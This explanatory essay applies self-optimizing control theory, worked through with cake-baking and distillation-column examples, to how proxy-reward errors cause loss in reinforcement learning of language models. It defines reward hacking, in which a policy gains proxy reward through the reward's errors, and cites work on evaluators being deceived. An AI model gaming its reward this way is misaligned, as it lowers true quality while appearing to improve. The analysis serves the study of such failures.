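# How Errors in a Reward Signal Become Loss, and Why the Sharpness of the Optimum Matters

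## Proxy rewards, optima and loss

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. A procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and to improve the model's mathematics and programming. They want correct and useful answers, but the reward is almost always a proxy, a number that mostly goes up when answers get better. Training increases the reward in any way that works, which can include producing answers that score highly only because of errors in the reward.

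The loss those errors cause depends partly on how steeply quality falls around the best possible behaviour. The steepness affects both how far an error moves the system and how much each step away from the optimum reduces quality. Chemical engineers have long worked on a related problem, because a plant also has to run near an optimum that shifts and that nobody can observe directly. Their approach is called self-optimizing control.

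### The cake and the cook book

*Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000) introduces the subject with the example of baking a cake, and *Self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2003) works through it. A baker must decide how much heat to put into the oven and how long to leave the cake in it. The aim is a good cake, as measured by, say, the average rating from a test panel. Working out the best heat input for every cake would be laborious, because room temperature and gas pressure vary and a wood fire burns unevenly. Bakers instead use a thermostat to hold the oven at 200 °C and take the cake out after a fixed time, with both figures taken from a cook book. If the gas pressure drops, the thermostat lets in more gas without the baker having to notice the change.

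The panel's rating is the *true objective*: what the people in charge want, expressed as a function V of what the baker does. Oven temperature is a *controlled variable*, a measured quantity that a system holds at a chosen value in order to stay near the optimum, and 200 °C is its *setpoint*. The *loss* is the true value at the best point minus the true value at the point reached. If the best cake this kitchen could produce would get 9 out of 10 and today's cake gets 7, the loss is 2. (Machine learning also has a "training loss", the quantity that a training algorithm drives down. It is a different thing.)

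A proxy is needed once the panel becomes too expensive. Suppose an industrial bakery mounts a camera over the conveyor belt, scores every cake by how close its crust comes to a deep brown, and tunes the ovens to raise the score. The score is a *proxy reward*, the signal that the bakery maximises in place of the true objective. Over a wide range, browner cakes are better, so the camera is useful. Beyond that range, the score keeps rising while the cake dries out.

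Skogestad minimises a cost J, so his panel gives the best cake 1 and the worst 10. Rewards are maximised instead. The two conventions differ only by a sign, V = −J, and Skogestad makes the same switch when profit is the natural measure. His loss, the actual cost minus the lowest attainable cost, equals the highest attainable V minus the actual V. From here on, higher values are better for every objective, including his.

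### How a language model gets its reward

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its outputs. Lambert (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The thermostat observes the room temperature and turns a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 °F, and 0 otherwise. It might learn the policy "on below 70, off at 70 or above." A language model observes a prompt and chooses an entire reply, and its policy is a neural network that gives every possible reply a probability.

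Nobody can write down the true objective for replies to arbitrary prompts. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider three substitutes:

- A *reward model* is a second neural network that learns from human comparisons. Annotators see two replies to one prompt and pick the better, and the network learns scores whose difference predicts the pick. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means an 88 per cent chance of winning.
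- An *automatic verifier* is a fixed program that checks the reply, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. It often awards something for the right format as well, so that it can find the answer.
- A *model used as a judge* is a language model that reads the question, the reply and some scoring instructions, and returns a mark, such as a whole number from 1 to 5.

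All of these are proxies. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective", and a verifier that checks only the last line of a solution does not check the reasoning above it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy gains proxy reward through the proxy's errors without improving on the true objective.

The usual precaution is the *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. In the standard form, which appears for example in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training maximises

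average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over replies the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under the new policy than under the reference, so it is zero when the two policies are identical. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback still include the penalty in 2026. But Ackermann and colleagues point to recent models trained on rewards from fixed rules whose developers left it out, since it slows training and may not improve the result.

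### Gradient and curvature

The *gradient* of an objective is its slope, the change in value per unit of change in the decision. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero. *Curvature*, with the symbol H, measures how quickly the slope steepens on the way down, and therefore how fast the value falls off around the peak. In one dimension, close to a peak at x₀,

V(x) = V(x₀) − ½ H (x − x₀)².

This is a parabola that opens downwards. Its gradient is −H(x − x₀), and H is minus the second derivative of V.

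Suppose two cakes are both worth 9 points when baked at 200 °C, and count temperature in steps of ten degrees. The value of a delicate sponge with H = 4 follows a narrow parabola, falling to 7 points at 210 °C and 1 point at 220 °C. The value of a fruit cake with H = 0.4 follows a broad one, falling only to 8.8 and 8.2. The sponge has a sharp optimum in oven temperature and the fruit cake a flat one. With several decisions at once, H becomes a matrix (minus the matrix of second derivatives of V), and V can fall steeply in one direction and gently in another. For example, a cake's score might depend strongly on temperature but barely change with five more minutes in the oven.

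Some optima lie at a physical limit rather than on a rounded peak. If a valve works best fully closed, for example, the operator can close it and lose nothing. Skogestad treats these cases as easy and analyzes only interior optima, where no physical limit marks the right value.

### Missing the point, and aiming at the wrong one

Suppose that 200 °C really is best and the baker sets the oven to it, but the thermostat's thermometer reads ten degrees high. The oven then stays at 190 °C. The gap between a controlled variable's actual value and its setpoint is the *implementation error*, and it comes from faulty measurement or imperfect control.

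Suppose the bakery repairs the thermometer and chooses the temperature that maximises the camera's score. If the score peaks at 215 °C, the ovens run at exactly 215 °C. The implementation error is zero, but the cake is dry because the bakery maximised the wrong quantity. *Objective error* is the difference between the proxy reward and the true objective, as a function of what the system does. Here it has a value in rating points at every temperature, and it causes the fifteen-degree gap between the chosen temperature and the best one.

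Both faults leave the oven at the wrong temperature and cause loss, but the shape of the true objective affects them in opposite ways. The thermometer reads ten degrees high whatever is in the oven, and this error harms the sponge far more than the fruit cake. The size of the camera's fifteen-degree error, by contrast, depends on the cake. Its score can be treated as true quality plus a steady bonus for browner crusts. With the sponge, true quality drops so fast above 200 °C that the drop soon outweighs the bonus, and the score peaks at a temperature only slightly too high. With the fruit cake, quality drops more slowly, so the same bonus moves the peak much further. A sharp optimum in the true objective therefore makes an implementation error cause more loss and, for a given bonus, an objective error cause less.

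A milder error occurs when the objective is correct but the setpoint is out of date. The cookbook's 200 °C may have been right in its author's kitchen, while 205 °C would be best with today's flour. Skogestad calls the difference between the setpoint and the best value under present conditions the *setpoint error*. It adds to the implementation error. If the oven is at 190 °C, the setpoint is 200 °C and the best temperature is 205 °C, the implementation error is 10 °C and the setpoint error is 5 °C, for a total of 15 °C.

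Language models can go wrong in the same ways. If a developer wants replies of about 200 words and the trained policy averages 230, that is an implementation error in length. If instead the reward model scores long replies higher, a bias that Lambert lists among the method's known problems, training may reach the reward model's optimum exactly, at 400 words, and the error is in the objective.

### Where the engineering idea comes from

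In a chemical plant, an optimiser, which may be software or an engineer, recomputes the setpoints perhaps once an hour or once a day, and control loops hold them in between. In *Studies in the synthesis of control structures for chemical processes*, Morari, Arkun and Stephanopoulos (1980) wanted to design such systems without relying on rules of thumb. Their central proposal was to look for a function of the process variables that, when held constant, automatically leads to the optimal adjustment of everything else. The plant would then stay at its optimum through most disturbances without waiting for new setpoints.

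The idea then went largely unused for twenty years. Skogestad thinks this was partly because the only example in the 1980 paper had its optimum at the limits of the controlled variables, an easy case in which the choice of variable looks unimportant. He asked for acceptable adjustments instead of optimal ones, using the loss to judge what is acceptable, and included implementation error, which Morari and colleagues had not considered. He defined self-optimizing control as achieving an acceptable loss with constant setpoints, without needing to reoptimise when disturbances occur. In their 2017 survey, *Self-Optimizing Control*, Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala credit him with first formulating the concept and stress that "self-optimizing" describes the choice of variables, not the controller.

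Accounting for implementation error can change which variable is best to control. In Skogestad's example, a central bank could keep its interest rate fixed with no implementation error, because it sets the rate itself. Many banks instead adjust the rate to hold inflation at a target, which they always miss slightly because they can't control or measure inflation perfectly. They accept this error because a constant inflation rate is likely to remain a sensible goal through more kinds of upheaval than a constant interest rate.

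### Four things called "sharp"

When the optimum is sharp, Skogestad recommends finding another controlled variable in which it is flatter. This advice makes sense only if sharpness depends on both the value and the variable it is plotted against. It also depends on the units, since the curvature of the sponge's rating per degree Celsius squared is 3.24 times its curvature per degree Fahrenheit squared. Process control and machine learning together use "sharp" to describe four different curves.

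| What rises and falls | As a function of | Example | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | the signal (the controlled variable) | points lost per degree of error in oven temperature | Skogestad |
| True value | the decision | points lost per unit of error in heat input | Skogestad |
| Proxy reward | the output | jump in a judge's mark between two nearly identical replies | Ackermann and colleagues |
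| Expected proxy reward | the network's weights | drop in the average mark after a small change to the weights | Ackermann and colleagues |

A conclusion about one of these curves does not carry over to another without an argument. The difference is greatest between true value and proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar replies. If so, a judge that gives very different marks to two nearly identical replies must have misjudged at least one of them, and a spike in the proxy is evidence of a mistake. A sharp peak in the *true* objective, however, may simply be a fact about the task, as when a sum that is off by one is worthless. Training can sensibly steer away from spikes in the proxy, but it should not steer away from correct sums. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in reasoning tasks one could hold that only a single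 answer in a single format deserves any reward, which would make the true reward discontinuous.

Ackermann and colleagues estimate sharpness over the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by perturbing a trained model 32 times and recording the largest fall in expected proxy reward. Their proof that flatness over the weights implies flatness over outputs assumes that outputs vary continuously, that the policy scatters them around a mean in a bell curve of fixed width, and that the proxy reward is smooth in the output. A language model meets none of these assumptions exactly. It picks discrete fragments of words, and there is no obvious distance between one reply and another, so for language models the case rests on experiments. The proof also covers only errors that show up as spikes, so flatness does not rule out a region where the proxy is wrong but flat.

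The curve of true value against the decision and the curve of true value against the controlled variable are related simply by the *gain* G, which is how much the controlled variable changes when the decision changes by one unit. In a toy problem of Skogestad's, one candidate variable has a gain of 0.1 and another has a gain of 20. A one-unit error in the first shifts the decision by ten units, while the same error in the second shifts it by a twentieth of a unit. The true objective is the same parabola in both cases when plotted against the decision, but when plotted against the controlled variable, it is extremely narrow for the first and almost flat for the second.

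## How an implementation error in a controlled variable becomes loss

The oven that stood at 190 °C when 205 °C would have been best was wrong for two reasons. Its setpoint was five degrees out of date, and its thermometer kept it ten degrees below the setpoint. For any controlled variable c, with setpoint c_s and best value c_opt under present conditions,

c − c_opt = (c_s − c_opt) + (c − c_s).

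The left side is the total error, the first bracket is the setpoint error, and the second is the implementation error. Skogestad treats the setpoint and implementation errors as generally independent because disturbances cause the first, while instruments and controllers cause the second.

Once a plant has settled, most of the implementation error comes from the instruments. *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables* (Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues, 2003) explains this by integral action, a standard feature of controllers. A controller with integral action keeps adjusting until the measured value equals the setpoint, so the only remaining error is in the measurement itself. Someone who sets the decision directly gets no such correction. *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) gives the example of a wood-fired pizza oven, where nobody can hold the heat input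 at a chosen value even if they know the right one.

### The loss formula

Write x for the decision (the gas flow to the oven, say), x_opt for its best value under present conditions, and e = x − x_opt for the error in the decision. Close to x_opt, a smooth objective is approximately

V(x) ≈ V(x_opt) + gᵀe − ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the gradient at x_opt and H is the curvature. With several decisions, e is a column of errors, and the raised T turns a column into a row so that the products come out as single numbers. With one decision, the last term is simply ½He².

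The gradient is zero at an interior optimum, so the middle term vanishes and leaves

loss ≈ ½ eᵀHe.

Morari and colleagues had also expanded the cost in this way, but around a fixed point, the optimum for normal conditions. Halvorsen and colleagues expand it around the current optimum, which shifts with disturbances. The expansion then needs no separate terms for the disturbance, since the disturbance affects the loss only through e. H may change a little as the optimum moves, but for small disturbances the effect on the loss is negligible.

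The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, and two errors in the same direction cause more loss together than the sum of their separate losses. The delicate sponge has H = 4 when temperature is measured in steps of ten degrees. A setpoint error of five degrees alone would lose 0.5 points, and an implementation error of ten degrees alone would lose 2 points. Together they put the oven fifteen degrees off and lose 4.5 points. If they were in opposite directions, the oven would be five degrees off and the loss would be 0.5 points. If both errors vary independently around zero from one bake to the next, these increases and decreases in loss cancel on average, and the expected loss is the sum of the separate losses, 2.5 points for errors of this typical size.

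For random errors in several decisions, let S be their covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and its other entries record how far the errors rise and fall together. If the errors average zero,

expected loss ≈ ½ tr(HS),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one decision this is half the curvature times the variance. A constant bias m adds ½ mᵀHm, so a thermometer that always reads ten degrees high costs something even if it never fluctuates. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala give an equivalent formula for normally distributed disturbances and measurement errors. They point out that the worst case is then unbounded, since a normal error can be arbitrarily large, while the average stays finite.

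The off-diagonal entries can matter enormously. Halvorsen and colleagues constructed a problem with two decisions and the curvature matrix

H = [244 222; 222 202],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Suppose each decision misses its best value by one unit. If both are too high, the loss is ½(244 + 222 + 222 + 202) = 445. If one is too high and the other too low, it is ½(244 − 222 − 222 + 202) = 1. For uncorrelated errors with a variance of one, the expected loss is ½(244 + 202) = 223. The top of this objective is a long, narrow ridge, where a step along the crest costs almost nothing and a step of the same length across it is ruinous.

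### What the gain does to the curvature

So far the error has been in the decision, but a control system makes its errors in c. The gain G connects the two. Near the optimum, c − c_opt = G(x − x_opt), and therefore

e = G⁻¹(c − c_opt).

Putting this into the loss formula gives

loss ≈ ½ (c − c_opt)ᵀ (G⁻ᵀHG⁻¹) (c − c_opt),

where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of G⁻¹. The matrix in the middle is the curvature as seen in the controlled variable. For one decision and one controlled variable it is H/G², so a gain ten times as large makes the optimum a hundred times flatter.

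Suppose turning the gas up one notch raises the temperature inside the oven by ten degrees and the temperature of the door's outer surface by one degree. A baker could bake the sponge by holding either temperature constant. If the baker uses the inside temperature and the thermometer is off by two degrees, the gas is off by a fifth of a notch and the cake loses 0.08 of its 9 points. The same error in a thermometer on the door puts the gas off by two notches and loses the cake 8 points, even though the oven and recipe haven't changed.

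Changing the controlled variables changes the ridge problem just as much. Halvorsen and colleagues assume that one measurable quantity responds to the two decisions with gains of 11 and 10, and another with gains of 10 and 9. The curvature with respect to these quantities is only [4 −2; −2 2]. If a controller holds them with uncorrelated errors of variance one, the expected loss from those errors is ½(4 + 2) = 3. Setting the decisions directly, with errors of the same size, gives an expected loss of 223.

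Sharpness therefore depends on both the task and the controlled variable. H depends on the task and, as Halvorsen and colleagues note, doesn't change with the choice of controlled variable. G depends on the controlled variable, which the designer can often choose.

A high gain helps only if the error does not grow along with it. Switching the thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both the gain and every error by 1.8, so the cake comes out the same. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala prove more generally that rescaling a controlled variable leaves the loss unchanged. How strongly the variable responds to the decision therefore matters only relative to the size of its own errors.

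Engineers face this problem when they place thermometers in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling. In a case study Skogestad reported in 1998, temperatures at the end of the column were unusable because their response was too small relative to the measurement noise. Temperatures near the middle responded well enough, but disturbances moved their best values too much. The best compromise between implementation error and setpoint error was between the end and the middle.

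In the extreme case, the gain is zero, as it is for any variable that peaks where the true value peaks, including the true value itself. A thermostat could not hold a cake's rating at 9 even with an instant, perfect reading of the rating. Near the peak, changing the gas barely changes the rating, and a reading of 8.8 could mean the oven is either too hot or too cold.

### Optima at a limit, flat optima and sharp optima

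Skogestad divides optima into three classes according to how hard they are to hold.

- *At a constraint.* The best value of c is the lowest or highest that the system allows, as with the closed valve or a sprinter who runs flat out over 100 metres. A constant setpoint at the limit costs nothing.
- *Unconstrained and flat.* The best value lies somewhere inside the permitted range, but V hardly changes around it. The controller will miss the setpoint by a little, and the miss is cheap.
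- *Unconstrained and sharp.* The best value lies inside the range and V falls steeply on both sides, so every miss is expensive.

If the value and all the limits are linear in the decisions, there is always an optimum at the limits, and the problem of what to hold constant disappears. Interior optima come from curved objectives. For example, a marathon runner who starts at full effort will not finish well, so the best starting effort is somewhere below the maximum, and the runner has to find it.

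Only a sharp interior optimum requires very accurate instruments. To keep the loss below 0.1 points, a baker has to hold the sponge within about 2.2 degrees of its best temperature, while the fruit cake, with a tenth of the curvature, allows about 7 degrees. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. A better thermometer helps, but once it can't be improved further, the remaining option is to follow Skogestad's advice and change the controlled variable, for instance from the temperature of the oven door to the temperature inside.

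### A distillation column

Skogestad tested the analysis on a model of a column that separates propylene from propane. The two are hard to separate, so the column has 110 theoretical stages and returns about fifteen times as much liquid to its top as it receives in feed. Propylene leaves at the top and must be at least 99.5 per cent pure. Propane leaves at the bottom with some propylene in it.

For a given feed and pressure, the operator has two decisions left. One is used to hold the top purity at 99.5 per cent, since purer propylene takes more energy to make and earns no higher price. The other, how much vapour to boil up, has an interior optimum. More vapour recovers propylene that would otherwise leave at the bottom, but vapour costs money. At Skogestad's prices, profit peaks at about 4.5 dollars a minute, when the bottom product contains about 4 per cent propylene. He set the acceptable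 loss at 0.04 dollars a minute, roughly 20,000 dollars a year.

He then compared several variables that a controller could hold constant to stay near this peak. In the ratios below, F is the feed, D the top product, L the liquid returned to the top and V the vapour boiled up from the bottom (V and L here are flows, not the objective and the loss). The table gives the loss in dollars a minute from a 20 per cent implementation error and from the setpoint error that arises when the propylene content of the feed drops from 65 to 50 per cent.

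| Variable held constant | Setpoint | Value with the 20% error | Loss from the 20% error | Loss from the poorer feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propylene fraction at the bottom | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| L/F | 15.065 | 18.08 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| V/F | 15.704 | 18.85 | 0.127 | 0.001 |
| L/D | 23.57 | 28.28 | 0.130 | 1.096 |
| D/F | 0.639 | 0.766 | infeasible | infeasible |

With a 20 per cent implementation error, only controlling the bottom composition keeps the loss within the limit. Controlling L/F, V/F or L/D gives a loss about three times the limit. For the poorer feed, however, L/F and V/F give a smaller loss than the bottom composition. An analysis that considered only disturbances would have ranked L/F and V/F first.

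The gain explains most of the difference between 0.012 and 0.119. Skogestad also calculated the best operating point for a higher propylene price, which gives a second point on the same physical curve because prices do not affect how the column behaves. Between the two points, L/F rises by 4.3 per cent and the bottom composition falls by 12.5 per cent, about 2.9 times as much. A 20 per cent error in the composition should therefore correspond to an error of only about 7 per cent in L/F. By the square law, an error in L/F should cause about 8.4 times the loss caused by the same percentage error in the composition. The table gives a factor of 9.9, which is close given that the formula is local and the errors are large.

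Comparing raw curvatures would have given the opposite answer. A parabola through the tabulated losses has a curvature of about 375 in the bottom composition and 0.026 in L/F, which makes the optimum look about 14,000 times sharper in the composition. But the composition is near 0.04 with an assumed error of 0.008, while L/F is near 15 with an assumed error of 3. When the size of these errors is taken into account, the optimum is flatter in the composition.

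Skogestad nevertheless proposed holding L/F. He expected the real loss with the bottom composition to be larger than the table shows, because composition instruments are often unreliable and expensive, and controlling the purity at both ends of a column is difficult. A liquid flow is simple to hold. He also wrote that the implementation error was not important in this case study, which is hard to reconcile with losses three times his own limit. The choice makes sense if the real error in L/F is well below 20 per cent. By the square law, the loss stays within 0.04 dollars if the error is below about 12 per cent.

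The top purity is in the "easy" class because its optimum lies at a constraint, but it can still cause a loss when the controller cannot hold that constraint exactly. An operator who must never sell propylene below 99.5 per cent may aim for 99.6 to be safe. In Skogestad's calculation this margin costs between 0.086 and 0.093 dollars a minute, more than twice the loss limit, whichever other variable the controller holds. Almost all of this loss remains even if the operator reoptimises everything else. The slope of V at a constraint is generally not zero, so the first-order term remains and the loss grows in proportion to the margin. Skogestad concluded that the controller should keep the purity close to its specification.

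### Where the formula stops

The formula assumes that V is smooth, that H stays about the same over the whole error, and that the same limits apply before and after a disturbance. Skogestad (in the 2004 paper) considers the assumption about H the more serious limitation in practice, since H is often not constant and the optimum may lie near "the edge of a cliff". A parabola fitted at the optimum does not capture a cliff a short distance away.

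The ratio D/F has such an edge because the top product cannot carry away more propylene than the feed brings in. With 65 per cent propylene in the feed and 99.5 per cent in the top product, D/F cannot exceed 0.65/0.995, or 0.653. The setpoint of 0.639 is only about 2 per cent below this limit, and an upward error of 20 per cent would require a ratio of 0.766, which the column cannot achieve at any setting. When the feed drops to 50 per cent propylene, the limit falls to 0.503 and the column cannot achieve even the setpoint.

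An operator who watches the loss may not notice that operation is close to infeasible because, as Skogestad remarks of a chemical reactor, the loss generally does not become large beforehand. The same can happen in his example of blending petrol from streams of different quality. In the 2004 paper, a controller keeps the total flow at one kilogram a second and the octane number at exactly 98. Suppose it also holds the flow of the 105-octane stream constant while a cheaper stream improves from its usual 95 octane. At Skogestad's prices, the loss works out to about a quarter of a cent per kilogram when the cheaper stream reaches 96 octane and about half a cent at 96.3, on petrol that costs some 13 cents a kilogram to make. Above 96.3 octane, the controller can no longer meet its setpoints, because doing so would require a negative flow of another stream.

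The loss formula would have given such a variable a mediocre rating without showing that it could be infeasible. Engineers therefore have to check feasibility separately, with realistic errors included. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala warn that an analyst who leaves out measurement noise to save computing time may select a variable that is infeasible in the real plant.

One remedy is to move the setpoint away from the edge. The formula can estimate the loss from this deliberate setpoint error. Halvorsen and colleagues advise against this remedy for variables with a low gain, because G⁻¹ turns even a modest safety margin into a large change in the decision.

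## How an error in the maximised objective becomes loss

The bakery that let its camera choose the oven temperature was maximising V + E, where V is the true objective and E is the objective error. Both depend on the decision x. A system that maximises the proxy reward stops at the peak of V + E, while the true optimum x_opt is at the peak of V alone. The loss depends on how far apart the two peaks are and on how fast V falls between them.

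### How far the peak moves

With e = x − x_opt as before, the true objective near its peak is V(x_opt) − ½ eᵀHe. For the error, a straight-line approximation is enough to start with:

E(x) ≈ E(x_opt) + gᵀe.

Here g is the gradient of E at the true optimum. (The same letter stood earlier for the gradient of V, which is zero at that point.) The slope of V + E is then g − He, and it vanishes at

e = H⁻¹g.

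Substituting this displacement into the loss ½ eᵀHe gives

loss ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

With a single decision, the peak moves by g/H and the loss is g²/(2H). Suppose the camera adds 0.6 points for every ten degrees of extra heat. The fruit cake has H = 0.4, so its score peaks 1.5 ten-degree steps too high, at 215 °C, and the cake loses 0.45 points. For the sponge, with H = 4, the peak moves by only 1.5 degrees and the loss is 0.045 points.

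Only the slope of the error E at the optimum moves the peak, so the height of E does not appear in the formula. A camera that gave every cake three points too many would do no harm. A proxy equal to 0.7 times the true objective V is also harmless. Its error, −0.3V, can be large, but the slope of that error is zero wherever the slope of V is zero.

The loss cannot be seen in the proxy reward alone. Between the true peak and the proxy's peak, E rises by gᵀH⁻¹g, V falls by half that amount, and the proxy reward rises by the other half. When the bakery raises the baking temperature of its fruit cake from 200 to 215 °C, the camera's score rises by 0.45 points and the panel's rating falls by 0.45.

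The straight-line approximation leaves out the error's curvature. Including it changes the displacement to (H + K)⁻¹g, where K is minus the matrix of second derivatives of E. A bonus that grows faster at higher temperatures has a negative K. With K = −0.2, the fruit cake's score peaks at 230 °C instead of 215 °C, while the sponge's peak barely moves. The approximation therefore becomes inaccurate first at flat optima, where even a small K is comparable to H. If K cancels H, the proxy has no peak near the true optimum.

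### The same curvature, the opposite effect

The table uses the simple objective V = −½Hx², which peaks at zero, to compare an implementation error of 0.5 in x with an objective error whose gradient is 0.5.

| Curvature H | Loss from the implementation error | Displacement from the objective error | Loss from the objective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
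| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

As with the sponge and the fruit cake, a sharper peak raises the loss from a given displacement but lowers the loss from a given error in the objective. The objective error shifts the chosen point by a distance inversely proportional to H. Because loss grows with the square of that distance, the smaller shift more than offsets the sharper peak's greater loss at any given distance.

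Most systems have both errors. The total displacement is then g/H + e, with e the implementation error, and the loss is ½H(g/H + e)². If the two errors are independent and average zero, the cross term disappears and

expected loss = ½ (g²/H + He²),

where g and e now stand for the typical (root-mean-square) sizes of the errors. This is smallest at H = g/e, where both errors displace the system equally far and the expected loss is ge. With both errors at 0.5, the best curvature is 1 and the expected loss is 0.25. At a curvature of 0.25 or 4, it is 0.53. Correlation between the errors would change the loss but not the best curvature, because the cross term does not contain H.

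A bakery can't choose a cake's curvature, so the ratio g/e is mainly useful for deciding which error to fix first. If the camera bonus is 0.6 points per ten degrees and the thermometer is typically ten degrees off, g/e is 0.6. The sponge's curvature is far above this value. It loses 2 points to the thermometer and 0.045 to the camera, so the bakery should buy a better thermometer. The fruit cake's curvature is below 0.6, and it loses 0.2 points to the thermometer and 0.45 to the camera, so the bakery should fix the camera bonus first.

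A designer can often choose the controlled variable, and this choice affects only one of the two loss terms. In a variable with gain G, the gradient of E becomes g/G and the curvature becomes H/G². The gains cancel, so the loss from the objective error is still g²/(2H). Skogestad's advice to find a variable in which the optimum is flatter therefore reduces the loss from implementation error without changing the loss from the objective error, provided that the target is still the peak of the same proxy.

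With several decisions, the reversal also applies to directions. Suppose the proxy in Halvorsen and colleagues' ridge problem adds one point for each unit of either decision. The loss is only 0.25, because the bonus pushes across the ridge, where V falls steeply. If the proxy instead adds one point per unit of the first decision and subtracts one per unit of the second, it pushes along the crest. The formula then gives a displacement of 106 units in the first decision and −116.5 in the second, with a loss of about 111. The exact figure means little, because a parabola is unlikely to describe a real objective over such a distance, but a maximiser does move far in directions that hardly affect true value.

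The displacement also depends on how long training runs. If training starts at the true optimum and takes t gradient steps of size η, the displacement in one dimension is at most the smaller of g/H and ηtg. On a very flat peak, ηtg is the smaller limit, so stopping early prevents most of the loss. On a sharp peak, training quickly reaches the wrong optimum, but it is close to the true one.

### The gradient as a controlled variable

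The formula that makes sharpness dangerous and the one that makes it protective are the same formula applied to different controlled variables. This claim is a derivation from the two formulas, not a published result of the control literature, although that literature contains what is needed to check it.

A procedure that climbs until the gradient vanishes treats the gradient as a controlled variable with a setpoint of zero. Near the optimum the true gradient is −He, so its gain with respect to the decision is −H. But the procedure uses the gradient of V + E, which differs from the true gradient by g. When this observed gradient is zero, the true gradient is −g. This is an implementation error in the controlled variable, like the error a thermometer causes by reading too high.

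The curvature with respect to a controlled variable is G⁻ᵀHG⁻¹. For the gradient, G = −H, so the curvature is H⁻¹ and an error g causes a loss of ½ gᵀH⁻¹g, as before. The sponge's optimum is sharp in temperature but flat in the gradient, because the gradient changes so quickly with temperature that an error of 0.6 points per step corresponds to only 1.5 degrees.

Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala give the matching expression for the local loss, which equals ½ gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the plant's leftover gradient and H is the curvature. They also call the conditions for optimality, here a zero gradient, the ideal self-optimizing variables. These conditions usually contain unmeasured quantities, so engineers have to reconstruct them from a model or from experiments on the plant.

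In one of the survey's examples, a plant has the cost (x − d)², where d is a disturbance, so the curvature is 2. Without measurement noise, an engineer can keep the plant exactly at its optimum by holding constant either the first measurement or the second measurement minus four times the third. The measurement gains imply that, apart from the sign, the first quantity is a twentieth of the gradient and the second is ten times the gradient. With measurement noise of overall size one, the survey gives a worst-case loss of 100 for the first and 0.0425 for the second.

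Both engineers hold the gradient at zero, but one measures it far more accurately. The formula for objective error reproduces both figures. One unit of noise in the first measurement causes an error of 20 in the gradient, which gives a loss of 20²/(2 × 2) = 100. In the combined measurement, the noise can reach √17, which causes an error of about 0.41 in the gradient and gives a loss of 0.0425.

A more recent definition supports the choice of the gradient as the controlled variable. In *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) call a controlled variable perfect if holding it constant keeps the plant optimal and if the decision has a significant effect on it. They show that A(x − x_opt) qualifies for any invertible matrix A. Near the optimum the gradient has this form, with A = −H. The objective itself fails the second condition, for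 the same reason that a thermostat cannot hold a cake's rating at 9. A maximiser avoids this problem by using the rating's slope, which changes sign at the peak, so the baker can tell from it which way to turn the gas. However, the proof assumes noise-free measurements, so it shows that the gradient is the right variable to hold constant but not how much loss an error in the gradient causes.

### A bound that needs no curvature

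All of this assumes a smooth peak and a small displacement. A cruder result needs neither. Suppose the proxy is never more than ε away from the true objective, whatever the system does, and let x̂ be the decision that maximises the proxy. Since x̂ scores at least as high as x_opt on V + E,

V(x_opt) − V(x̂) ≤ E(x̂) − E(x_opt) ≤ 2ε.

The factor of two arises because the proxy can underrate the best option by ε and overrate another by ε. If two recipes have true scores of 7.0 and 6.1 and the camera can be off by up to half a point, it can score them 6.5 and 6.6. The bakery then picks the worse recipe and loses 0.9 points, just under the limit of 2ε = 1.

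This bound also limits the loss at a flat optimum. The local formula g²/(2H) grows without limit as H shrinks, but an error confined between −ε and ε cannot keep the same slope indefinitely. If the camera is never more than 0.2 points off, a bonus of 0.6 points per ten degrees cannot continue for seven degrees, and the fruit cake can't lose more than 0.4 points.

Many systems act in a series of steps and collect a reward at each. Designers usually multiply each reward by a discount γ < 1 for every step of delay. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if the reward at every step is within ε of the true one, every policy's total is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true total, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2, on a scale where rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement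 Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves a version that also allows the discount to be wrong, and it reduces to this bound when the discount is right.

Xu and colleagues found that planning less far ahead can help when a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour is poor. In four grid-world tasks with a true discount of 0.99, the discount that best reproduced the expert's choices was lower, regardless of the amount of data. A shorter horizon limits overfitting of the inferred reward but gives too little weight to distant consequences.

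Even without a value for ε, the first inequality in the bound shows that a maximiser can lose true value only by moving to where E is higher. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding theorem for training from human feedback when the evaluators see only part of what the system does. Suppose a policy is best by apparent value but not by true value. On average, evaluators must then overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do a truly best policy that is not also best by apparent value.

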